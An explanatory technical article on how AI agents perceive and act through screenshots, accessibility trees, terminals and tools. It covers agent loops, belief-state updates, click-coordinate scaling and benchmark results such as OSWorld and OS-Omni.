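# What AI agents perceive and how they act: screens, text interfaces, terminals, tools and robot bodies

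## How an AI agent is connected to its environment

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing its surroundings, acting on them and adjusting to the result. Most agents of 2025 and 2026 use a large language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, to choose each step. The model itself only takes in a sequence of text and images and puts out more text. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, captures the screen, runs the command or drives the robot arm, then copies the result into the model's next input. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness.

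The environment is whatever the agent works on, such as a desktop computer, a website, a code repository or a kitchen. The environment state is everything that is true of the environment at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. An observation channel carries information about that state to the model, and an effector lets the model's output change the state. Designers disagree about which channels and effectors an agent should have.

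The arrangement is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld and their colleagues at the University of Washington built "softbots" (software robots) that worked through the Unix operating system. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) treated commands that change something, such as `mv` for moving a file, as effectors, and commands that report something, such as `pwd` for printing the current directory, as sensors. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) added file transfer and mail to the effectors and online directories to the sensors. A planning program chose which to use and in what order.

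### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want the company's Claude models to operate a desktop, describes one pass through the modern cycle. A user asks for a picture of a cat to be saved to the desktop. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools, and the model first outputs a request for a screenshot. After receiving the screenshot, it outputs a remark about opening the web browser and two tool calls. A tool call is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. The first call is for a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top, and the second is for another screenshot.

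The harness parses this reply, performs the click, captures the screen and appends both results to the conversation. It then calls the model again with the longer conversation. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches its maximum number of cycles.

The screenshot comes back as an image, while the click can return just "OK", which only confirms that the harness carried it out. The model needs a screenshot to tell whether a browser opened. If the harness shrinks the screenshot before sending it, it also has to scale the model's coordinates back up, or the click lands in the wrong place.

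A model can also send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because the typing goes into whatever the click selected. This protects against actions that the harness could not perform, but a click on the wrong button raises no error, so the harness still goes on to type the text.

Coding agents run on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's server converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model then produces new tokens, and the server converts them back into text. This text is either a message to the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file's contents. Codex runs the command, appends the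 output to the prompt, labeled with the call's identifier, and queries the model again.

Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. But old observations also stay in the prompt after the files they describe have changed. A model can accept only a limited number of tokens, called its context window, so when the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The harness therefore controls how much of the history the model still has, as well as what new input it receives.

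*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reduces the connection between an agent and its environment to three parts. A serializer turns the history of actions and observations into text, the model continues the text, and a parser extracts an action from the continuation. If the continuation is malformed, the parser finds no action, and the harness typically retries or uses a default action.

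Harnesses vary a good deal, so two agents with the same model can differ in what they are able to find out. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on carrying the same written instructions across different models and harnesses, names Claude Code and OpenCode among the widely used harnesses. It notes that some harnesses supply a rich set of file and web-search tools, while others offer only reading, writing and shell commands. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness also determines where to store state, when to validate results and when the run may stop.

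### Channels and effectors

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, sorts observations into images of the screen, text descriptions of the screen, and indirect observations such as the contents of a file or the reply from a web service. The agents' actions range from mouse and keyboard input, through commands aimed at a particular interface element, to ready-made functions like "send email" and freely written code. The table adds robots and pairs each kind of observation with the usual means of acting.

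| Observation channel | What it shows | What it omits | Usual effector | What the effector can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The display at one moment | Background processes, covered windows, content outside the scrolled view | Mouse and keyboard actions at pixel coordinates | Whatever a person could change from that screen |
| Accessibility tree or HTML | Names, roles and states of interface elements | Elements that developers left unlabeled, much of the visual appearance | Clicks and typing aimed at an element's identifier | The elements that the text lists |
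| Terminal output | Text that a command prints | Effects that the command does not report | Shell commands and scripts | Files, programs and settings within the agent's permissions |
| API response | Fields that a service returns | Fields that the service or its wrapper drops | Tool calls with named arguments | Records and services behind the function, such as a payment |
| Camera image | Visible surfaces in front of the robot | Hidden objects, weight, friction | Motor commands | The robot's position and the objects it touches |

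An accessibility tree is a structured text description of an interface, which developers first provided for screen readers. An API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that one program offers to others.

These pairings are conventions, and designers often mix them. Anthropic's starting example gives the model a shell and a text editor alongside the mouse. Channels also differ in whether they give the agent information it didn't request. A harness can attach a screenshot to every result, but an agent using a terminal or an API learns nothing about a file or record until it issues a command that reads it.

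### Partial observability

Sager and colleagues point out that a screenshot shows the application in the foreground, while the computer's state includes every running process. Two computers can produce the same screenshot even though only one has saved the document to disk. An environment is partially observable when an observation does not determine the state.

Its standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for it from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

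- S, the set of possible environment states
- A, the set of actions
- O, the set of possible observations
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition function: the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′
- Z(o | s′, a), the observation function: the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′

A full POMDP also has a reward function, which gives a score for taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

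Benchmark designers often borrow the framework. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents on professional programs such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, describes each run by an instruction, states, actions, observations and a transition function. It does not specify Z, because that would mean stating how probable every screen is under every condition of a Windows machine, which is hardly feasible. For agents on real computers, the POMDP is mostly a precise way to describe what information the agent lacks. People compute with it only in small problems.

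An agent that cannot read the state can still assign a probability to each possibility. This distribution, written b, is its belief state. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The old belief b(s) is the probability that the environment was in state s. Multiplying by T gives the probability that it was in s and that the action then moved it to s′. Summing over every possible s gives the predicted probability of s′ after the action, before the agent takes the new observation into account. Z then weights this prediction by how probable the actual observation would be if s′ were the true state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides each result by the total of them all to get probabilities that add up to one. The prediction step is easy to forget.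 Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a command will succeed. The command always prints nothing when it succeeds. When it fails, it produces an error message, but half the time the message is lost before it reaches the agent. The agent runs the command and receives no output.

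The agent predicts success with probability 0.8 and failure with probability 0.2. Silence has probability 1 after success and 0.5 after failure, so the joint probabilities are 0.8 for success with silence and 0.1 for failure with silence. The probability of success given silence is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. This is nine points higher than the agent's initial prediction, but there is still a one in nine chance that the command failed.

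With everything else unchanged, what the agent can conclude from silence depends on how reliably a failure prints an error. If failure always printed an error, Z would be zero for silence after failure, and silence would prove success. If failure never printed one, silence would leave the agent's estimate at 80%. The agent receives the same empty output in all three cases, so it can't tell from the output which case holds. An agent that takes silence as proof of success has in effect assumed that Z is zero for silence after failure, a mistake that coding agents also make in real terminals.

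The agent can check whether its action worked, for example by listing the directory where a new file should be. This takes one step and can show whether the action failed. If the chance of failure is one in nine, a conclusive one-step check saves steps on average when discovering the failure later would waste more than nine.

In a POMDP, such a check is an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that moves forward and crashes learns that it is in a dead end. Etzioni and colleagues did make the distinction when designing their softbot, because a planner with the goal of finding a file named `core-dump` might satisfy it by renaming `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. They marked some goals as "find-out" goals, which the planner had to meet without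 altering the fact in question.

An agent's beliefs also depend on what it remembers doing. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with equal belief in each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and sees that it is not at the goal. Its belief is now 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the last. After a second move east and the same observation, the figures are about 10%, 16% and 74%. The belief shifted, even though the squares looked the same both times, because the agent knew which moves it had made.

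A correctly computed belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the present state, so the agent could discard the history itself. A language-model agent usually keeps the transcript, and the model infers the present state from it, although some designers also supply an explicit written belief about the state.

### Four ways a channel falls short

Suppose an agent reports that it has saved a file, but the file does not exist. The channel between the agent and its environment may have omitted the failure, distorted it or delivered the information too late. The information may also have been available, but the agent never checked the channel. Each problem needs a different fix, and the trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations, can help identify which one occurred.

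An interface can omit information the agent needs. A screenshot cannot show some processes, and Sager and colleagues note that the text description of a Windows interface is often incomplete because applications use many different toolkits, some of them old. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, warns that tool results can also arrive without their qualifiers, such as the organism to which a finding applies or the scope of the search. The call completes normally, and the agent may read the result too broadly. The tool itself may not be at fault, because the qualifier can be lost anywhere between the tool and the agent.

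Distorted information reaches the agent but misrepresents the environment's state. Harnesses often shrink screenshots, which makes small text illegible or easy to misread, so Anthropic supplies a zoom action that captures part of the screen at full resolution. A plausible wrong value is worse than a blank field because the agent has no reason to check it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. Nothing in the response marks the failure. For example, a service might ignore a request to change a record and still report success. Reading the record back would expose this, and the paper lists that check but does not test it.

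A late observation accurately describes an earlier state of the environment. According to Sager and colleagues, most computer-use research assumes that the screen doesn't change between actions, so harnesses capture it only after the agent has acted. If an email arrives while the model is composing its next action, the model doesn't see it until the next capture. The POMDP above makes a similar simplification, since its observation depends on the state just reached. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that the observation can also depend on the previous state, though this requires tracking a larger set of states.

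An agent sometimes has a working way to observe its environment but does not use it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step succeeded. Sharper images or fuller text descriptions would not fix this, because the fault is in the agent's choice of actions. The harness can compensate by attaching a screenshot even when the model does not request one.

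### Why action is indirect

A language model acts by outputting text that requests an action. Unlike a person, who feels a light switch move while pressing it, the model can get information about the effect only from a later observation.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent learns the result. Most agent software assumes that the two agree, but on real networks they can differ. A server may complete an action after the agent has stopped waiting for the reply. A read made immediately after a change takes effect may still return the old value because it went to a copy that has not yet been updated. An operation with several parts may complete only some of them and still report success.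 Another program may alter a record after the agent last read it, so that a request that would have worked earlier fails.

A lost reply causes the most obvious damage. For example, an agent may request a payment that goes through but never receive the confirmation. If it assumes the payment failed and tries again, it will pay twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues handle ambiguous replies in the harness. Their wrapper waits, then checks whether the intended result already holds. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the action only on false. Each attempt carries the same idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and apply it only once. The check can return unknown because it is itself an observation and may be out of date. Somebody has to write such a check for each task, and it has to examine content, because a test for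 whether an invoice row exists would pass a row with the amount missing.

They tested the wrapper in a simulated environment with injected faults. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Over 300 runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, half of them with the wrapper, it significantly reduced duplicate actions and left the rate of task success about the same. The comparison somewhat favors the wrapper, because the agent in the other runs was instructed to retry failed calls without checking first. The experiment is good evidence that blind retries do harm and that a harness can prevent it. The runs don't show how often an agent would retry blindly if left to its own judgment.

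## The case for acting through the screen

Almost all everyday software has a graphical interface, with windows and menus that people click on. An agent that works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard can therefore use a program even if its developers didn't design it for agents. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* that such agents could automate a much wider variety of tasks, because nobody has to write an API for each program first.

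One interface can also serve every platform. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its software can supply screenshots, accessibility trees or both, but the experiments used only screenshots because every platform provides them. Accessibility trees vary by platform and application, and some are incomplete or missing.

The actions are uniform as well. The model outputs a click with coordinates, and the harness turns it into a mouse event on Linux, a tap command on Android or a call to Apple's testing tools on an iPhone. Engineers have to build this translation for each platform, but not for each application. Twelve tasks use a desktop computer and a phone together. For these, the harness mirrors the phone in a window on the desktop, so one screenshot shows both devices and one mouse operates both.

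Sager and colleagues expect agents that observe images and use low-level input to generalize better to unfamiliar software, because text such as HTML differs in structure from site to site and researchers often clean it up in ways that don't match real websites. This claim is stronger than the claim that every program has a screen, and it needs separate evidence.

The companies that sell these tools recommend them more selectively. For tasks that stay inside webpages, Anthropic points developers to a different tool that reads and acts on the page directly. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for the earlier model GPT-5.4, described mouse and keyboard actions as one option alongside developers' own tools and code written by the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends having the model write code. On a desktop, the model writes Python that calls PyAutoGUI, a library for moving the mouse and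 pressing keys. The model still works from screenshots and pixel coordinates, but its script can repeat a click in a loop or make it depend on a condition.

### From one screenshot to the next

Each step starts with a screenshot, which the harness often has to shrink. Anthropic's sample code limits the longer side to 1,568 pixels and the whole image to 1.15 million pixels. A 1512×982 laptop screen meets the first limit but exceeds the second, with about 1.48 million pixels. Shrinking both sides by a factor s multiplies the number of pixels by s², so the code uses s = √(1,150,000 / 1,484,784) ≈ 0.88. The model receives a 1330×864 image.

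The harness encodes this image as a string of characters and sends it to the model's server, where the model's vision encoder converts the picture into tokens. In *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains computer-use agents, the encoder's token allowance works out at one token for each 32×32-pixel square, so a 1000×1000 screenshot takes a little under 1,000 tokens. Anthropic says a screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, and a long task can need dozens of screenshots.

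The model then chooses an action. Anthropic's toolset has 17, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing keys and waiting. Most mouse actions need a position, and the numbers that the model outputs may not be pixels on the real screen. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, tell their model that the screen measures 1000×1000. The real one measures 1280×800, so the harness converts each coordinate. If the model clicks at (500, 250), the calculation is:

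- horizontal: 500 × 1280 / 1000 = 640
- vertical: 250 × 800 / 1000 = 200

The harness clicks at pixel (640, 200). If the target button covers pixels 590 to 690 across and 185 to 215 down, the click lands in the middle of it. If the harness skipped the conversion, it would click at pixel (500, 250), 140 pixels too far left and 50 too low, and miss the button even though the model had chosen the right one and located it correctly.

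This error grows with distance from the top left corner. A click near that corner may still work, but a click on any target more than 800 units down the grid would land below the bottom of the screen. Someone watching could easily conclude that the model has poor aim.

Scaling errors are common. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) identifies a mismatch between the image and the coordinate space as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. At the time, Anthropic's server silently shrank oversized screenshots, so the model worked from a smaller image than the harness assumed. The newer toolset rejects oversized screenshots instead. Macs cause a similar problem because their screenshots often have twice as many pixels per side as the coordinate system for clicks.

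After the click, the harness gives the application time to respond (half a second in Anthropic's sample code), then captures the screen again. A capture taken too early shows the old state, so Anthropic's 2024 instructions to its model, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced, suggested taking another screenshot if clicking on Firefox didn't open a window.

### Hitting the right target

Grounding links an intended target, such as the Save button, to a location where the agent can act. If the target is a rectangle with its top-left corner at (x₀, y₀), width w and height h, a click at (x, y) hits it when x₀ ≤ x < x₀ + w and y₀ ≤ y < y₀ + h.

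In one of OpenAI's sample harnesses, the model has to open the pickup details on a fictional parcel page, and the harness permits clicks only inside the control that opens them. It checks the click's position again immediately before clicking, in case the page has moved. A developer can add this check only when they know in advance which control is right.

Grounding can fail when an agent chooses the right element but locates it imprecisely. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 display, which is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 screenshot. Distances on the display are three times those in the screenshot, so a click three pixels off-center in the screenshot lands nine pixels off-center on the display, just outside the checkbox.

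Anthropic recommends zooming in, enlarging the controls or using keyboard shortcuts for such targets. In its tests, cutting the screenshot into tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it did not consistently help.

An agent can also click precisely on the wrong element. A form may have several buttons that could be the intended "Submit". If the model can already read them, a sharper image won't help, but a more specific instruction might, such as one that gives the button's color and the corner of the form it is in.

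An agent acting through the screen can click just outside its target or click the wrong button, and neither mistake raises an error. A near miss often lands on empty space and changes nothing, but clicking the wrong button can submit or delete something.

Clicking accurately and deciding what to click seem to be partly separate abilities. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had fewer near misses than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was the stronger reasoner. The later Opus 4.7 roughly matched Sonnet's precision. Some agents use separate models for the two tasks. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) studied one called Agent S2, in which a large model planned each step and a much smaller one turned the plan and a screenshot into coordinates.

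### Several actions from one screenshot

Sending several actions in one batch saves model calls. In Wang and colleagues' system, the harness takes no screenshot between batched actions unless the model includes one, so after the first action the agent relies on its prediction of what the screen looks like.

Wang and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. They rewarded completed tasks but not batching itself. Even so, the smaller model went from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its runs became 33–45% shorter without succeeding less often. They attribute this to the limit on steps, since a run that finishes within the limit earns more reward than one that doesn't.

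About 30% of the 22,361 steps examined from the larger model contained more than one action. In roughly three quarters of these batches, the model either typed text and then pressed a key, or moved the mouse and then scrolled. It sent 91% of its left clicks and 98% of its right clicks alone, but only 14% of its typing. This makes sense because a click often opens a menu or changes the view, so the agent needs a new screenshot to locate its next target.

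The paper's example of a learned batch is clicking File, Export and PDF in a single step. The model would have to predict where Export will appear before the File menu opens. Such chains must be fairly rare, since none of the twelve most frequent patterns contains two clicks.

### What one image leaves out

A screenshot leaves out anything scrolled out of view, so Lv and colleagues instruct their model to scroll down or zoom out before it treats something as unavailable.

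Keyboard focus is harder to check. Typed text goes to whichever element has the focus, and the only sign may be a thin outline or a blinking cursor, which a screenshot can miss if it is taken between blinks. The clipboard's contents are usually not visible, so an agent that has copied a paragraph may have to paste it somewhere to confirm what it copied.

The capture can also leave out part of what a person would see. Anthropic describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the browser's page. If the harness captures only the page, the model never receives an image of the menu and appears to fail at a simple task.

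The screen also hides background state and whether work has been saved. Shen and colleagues note that a document can look complete while the exported file or its internal formatting is wrong, so their evaluation inspects files and application databases at the end of a run. Other tests are less strict. In an example task from Lv and colleagues, the evaluation software saves the document before checking it, so an agent that forgot to save could still pass.

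A single image also contains no record of earlier steps. Lv and colleagues varied how many recent screenshots their agent kept, but left the text of the conversation in place. One task was to save several open blog articles as PDFs, each named after its article. The agent succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts with five screenshots, and in 5 of 8 with three. With only the latest screenshot, it failed every time because it left the files with their default names. It also failed every time with 8 or 15 screenshots because it kept repeating the same actions, which the researchers attribute to distraction by old images.

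The effect was much smaller across OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. The agent succeeded on 56.4% of attempts with one screenshot, 58.9% with five and 56.8% with fifteen. The PDF task is an extreme case, and the text history seems to preserve most of what the agent needs.

### Results from OSWorld to OS-Omni

The OSWorld benchmark, released in 2024, has 369 tasks in real applications such as LibreOffice and Chrome. Software checks the final state of the computer after each task. The human reference score is 72.4%. The table shows agents' progress on OSWorld and then on two harder successors.

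| Agent | Test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, with screenshot and accessibility tree | OSWorld | 12.2% | Abhyankar and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | OSWorld | 42.5% | Abhyankar and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 62.9% | Lv and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | OSWorld | 75.0% | Lv and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | OSWorld, 50 tasks | 91.6% each | Aggarwal and colleagues |
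| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, 52 tasks | 76.9% | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OS-Omni | 68.5% | Shen and colleagues |

The OSWorld scores are not strictly comparable. Agents had different step limits, and Aggarwal and colleagues gave partial credit and used a subset of tasks chosen to preserve the full test's ranking of agents. These differences are too small to explain a rise from 12% to over 90%. On OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues list four models with scores between 78.7% and 86.1%, all above the human reference.

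Early agents also took many unnecessary steps. In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the steps a person needs for each OSWorld task and compared them with the records of 16 agents. Even the highest-scoring agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as needed.

One measure combines success with efficiency by multiplying each success by the number of necessary steps divided by the number taken. A task that needs five steps and takes ten counts as half a success. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had a success rate of 41.4% but scored 28.2% on this measure. Its score fell to 17.4% when all the actions a person could perform from one screenshot counted as a single step.

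The agents were also slow. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person less than 30 seconds. In Agent S2, model calls for planning each step and reviewing its result took 75–94% of the time, while capturing the screen took less than 4%.

These figures are for the agents of 2025, and agents have become much faster since. GPT-6 Astra, on a low reasoning setting, averaged about 90 seconds per task on the 50-task subset. Shen and colleagues give 112 seconds as the human average for OSWorld. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, Astra's best result still took an average of about 21 minutes per task.

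OS-Omni comes closest to testing the universality argument, because its agents work from screenshots and use the same basic actions on every platform. Its 300 tasks take people 68 steps on average, compared with 15 for OSWorld. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent overall, trails the human score of 77.3% by about nine points, but the gap varies widely between platforms. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 beat people on Linux, but the best agent score on macOS is 54.2%, about 26 points below people, and the best on iOS is 41.7%, about 34 points below.

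The screen gives agents access to every platform, but they use some platforms better than others. One possible reason is that phones have controls that desktops lack, such as spinning wheels for choosing a date. Training may also favor Linux. Lv and colleagues, for example, trained and tested only on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. OS-Omni's results can't show how much each of these explains the difference.

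Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether skill carries over. They trained two models on tasks from desktop programs and imitation web applications. The models improved by 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified, which includes some of the same desktop programs. They improved by 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, a browser test with websites that were absent from the training.

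## The case for a text description of the interface

A screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a button or whether that button is enabled. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, point out that many programs already supply this information to screen readers through an accessibility tree. They argue that an agent should read the tree first and use the screenshot when the tree isn't enough.

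### From a page's code to a tree

A webpage arrives as HTML, which the browser converts into a set of objects called the DOM (Document Object Model). The DOM contains every element, attribute and piece of text in the code. The browser then derives the accessibility tree from the DOM. According to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*, an entry in the tree can have a role, a name, a description and a state. In an example from the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, the code `<button>Post Comment</button>` produces an entry with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable", which means a keyboard user can reach the button.

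In Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the rendering engine builds the tree and updates it when the page changes. It then passes the tree to the main browser process, which makes it available through the operating system's accessibility functions, as Chromium's *Blink Accessibility* explains. Desktop programs supply their own trees through the same functions. These functions differ by platform, so a harness that supports several platforms has to translate between them. For example, Chromium's *Accessibility Overview* notes that an element's main text is its "name" on Windows, its "label" on macOS and its "content description" on Android.

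An agent can also read the page's full HTML, but that includes styling and layout containers the agent rarely needs. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) rejected full HTML because it takes far more tokens than a tree or a screenshot.

### Acting by identifier

The harness usually flattens the tree into indented text and gives each element an identifier. An invented delivery form might look like this:

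```
[f1] form "Delivery details"
  [f2] textbox "Full name" value="Ada Mensah" required
  [f3] combobox "Country" value="Ghana" collapsed
  [f4] checkbox "Leave with a neighbor" unchecked
  [f5] checkbox "I accept the terms" unchecked required
  [f6] button "Continue" disabled
```

Each line gives an element's identifier in brackets, then its role, its name in quotation marks, and any value or states. The Continue button is disabled, probably because the box at f5 is unchecked. A screenshot might show that the button is disabled only by making it a paler gray. To check the box, the agent outputs `click("f5")`, and the harness finds the element and clicks it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) uses almost the same format for an imitation shopping site.

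Identifiers also allow more specific actions. *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on hospital paperwork, let agents with a tree choose from a dropdown menu in one action, `select(id, option)`. Agents with only screenshots had to use actions such as `click_coord(x, y)`.

A harness can click an element by looking up its rectangle and clicking in the middle, or by asking the program to perform the element's own action, which macOS calls `AXPress`. Either way, the model doesn't have to estimate pixel coordinates, so it can't narrowly miss, though it can still choose the wrong element. It also has to check the result. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Linux's accessibility interface only confirms that it invoked the action.

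### Marks on the screenshot

In another approach, called Set-of-Mark, the harness draws a numbered box around each interactive element in the screenshot, and the model chooses a number instead of estimating where to click. The boxes can come from the accessibility tree or from software such as OmniParser, which finds likely controls in the image. A harness can also send the tree as text alongside an unmarked screenshot.

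*ProSoftArena* compared these inputs on professional software. Agents using GPT-5 completed 28.9% of basic operations, such as adjusting an image's brightness, from screenshots alone. Marks raised this to 36.4%, and a screenshot with a tree raised it to 45.1%. On longer tasks within one program, however, agents did best with marks, completing 19.1%, compared with 13.5% with the tree and 8.6% with screenshots alone.

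The choice depends partly on the program's layout. When controls are tiny and tightly packed, the marks cover neighboring controls. Marks work better on toolbars full of icons, because the model can recognize the icon inside the box, while the tree may list the element as interactive without recording its meaning. When marks are drawn from a tree, the harness can't mark a control whose position the tree lacks, so the model may see the control but have no number to use to click it.

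Adding more inputs can also hurt performance. On Adobe Illustrator, the older Qwen2.5-VL model completed 21.1% of basic operations with marked and plain screenshots, but only 5.3% when it also received the full tree. These percentages would match four successes and one success out of 19 tasks, so they are weak evidence.

### Tests that change only the interface

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the same 2,910 short web tasks, such as filtering a table, in the same harness. It varied only what the model received and how the model referred to its target. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

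| Model | Screenshot and tree | Marked screenshot | Plain screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini scored 34 points higher with a tree than with plain screenshots, but marks alone raised its score by 30. Marks add little information about the page, so the model's main difficulty was probably aiming. Qwen3-VL-235B gained only 4 points from marks and another 23 from the tree, so it seems to have needed the text as well.

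GPT-5.4 did best with plain screenshots, which suggests that the tree matters less as models get better at using the screen. But the result depended on how cluttered the page was. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 completed 86.1% of tasks from plain screenshots and 81.6% with a tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it did better with a tree, completing 82.3% of tasks compared with 72.6% from plain screenshots.

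Trees can help even when the agent acts through a mouse and keyboard. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) kept the actions the same on 275 data-science tasks and changed only whether a tree accompanied the screenshot. With the tree, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 50.6% to 56.7% and GPT-5's from 23.6% to 29.8%. Of the nine models tested both ways, only OpenAI's computer-use agent got worse, from 8.1% to 6.6%.

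Wang, Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between the screen, the tree and commands that bypass the interface, then removed the screen or the tree. On OSWorld, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% with all three, 62.8% without the tree and 66.1% without the screen. Removing the screen made no clear difference to its score, but it took 12% more steps. This doesn't show that the tree alone is enough, because the agent could still use commands.

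GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80% of its calls to the screen and tree tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored about three points higher with this system than with a rival system that also offered all three options.

### Tactile's order of preference

Liu and colleagues' software, Tactile, gives existing agents a set order in which to use the available evidence. It runs mainly on macOS.

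1. Accessibility data comes first. If a button supports a native press action, Tactile uses that.
2. Text recognition comes next. If the tree has no useful name for a target but the word is visible, Tactile finds the word in the image and clicks its center.
3. Vision is the last resort, for areas such as the timeline in a video editor, which has neither useful tree entries nor readable text.

Tactile can combine these sources. If the recognized word "Send" overlaps an unnamed button in the tree, the model receives one target with both the word and the button's action. After an action that changes something, the agent reads the interface again to check for the expected effect, such as a dialog closing.

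With Tactile, OpenAI's Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks, up from 41.1% without it. The completion rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where the key controls had useful accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% on the rest. The larger gain where the accessibility data was better fits the argument for reading that data first, though Liu and colleagues give no margins of error.

Their comparison of four agents on 96 tasks is less informative. Codex's score rose from 38.5% to 50.0% and Claude Code's from 33.3% to 43.8%, but the scores with Tactile are based on the best result for each task across three settings, one of which doesn't use Tactile. An agent with three chances will usually beat an agent with one, even if the tool doesn't help. Liu and colleagues call these scores an upper bound.

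### Shortening the tree

Full trees can be very long. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, found that they averaged 8,758 tokens across OSWorld's tasks and 30,181 for spreadsheets. ("A11y" is a common abbreviation of "accessibility", with 11 standing for the omitted letters.) Their program shortens and reorganizes the tree in three stages:

- It separates pop-ups from the page behind them. It looks for elements that have newly appeared on an otherwise unchanged screen, or for words such as "cookie".
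- It removes duplicates and irrelevant elements, and cuts long paragraphs down to the parts near words from the user's request. It also replaces each element's top-left corner with its center, which is a safer place to click.
- It sorts the remaining elements by position and groups them into regions, such as a navigation panel.

This reduced the average to 1,910 tokens, or 22% of the original. With the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, the success rate on 358 tasks rose from 15.6% to 20.7%, compared with 7.0% for screenshots alone. A task counted as a success if either of two attempts worked.

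The tree's length was only part of the problem. Another method, which kept only the lines a small model judged relevant, also cut the tree to about a third of its length but scored 15.1%. None of the three stages beat the full tree when used alone.

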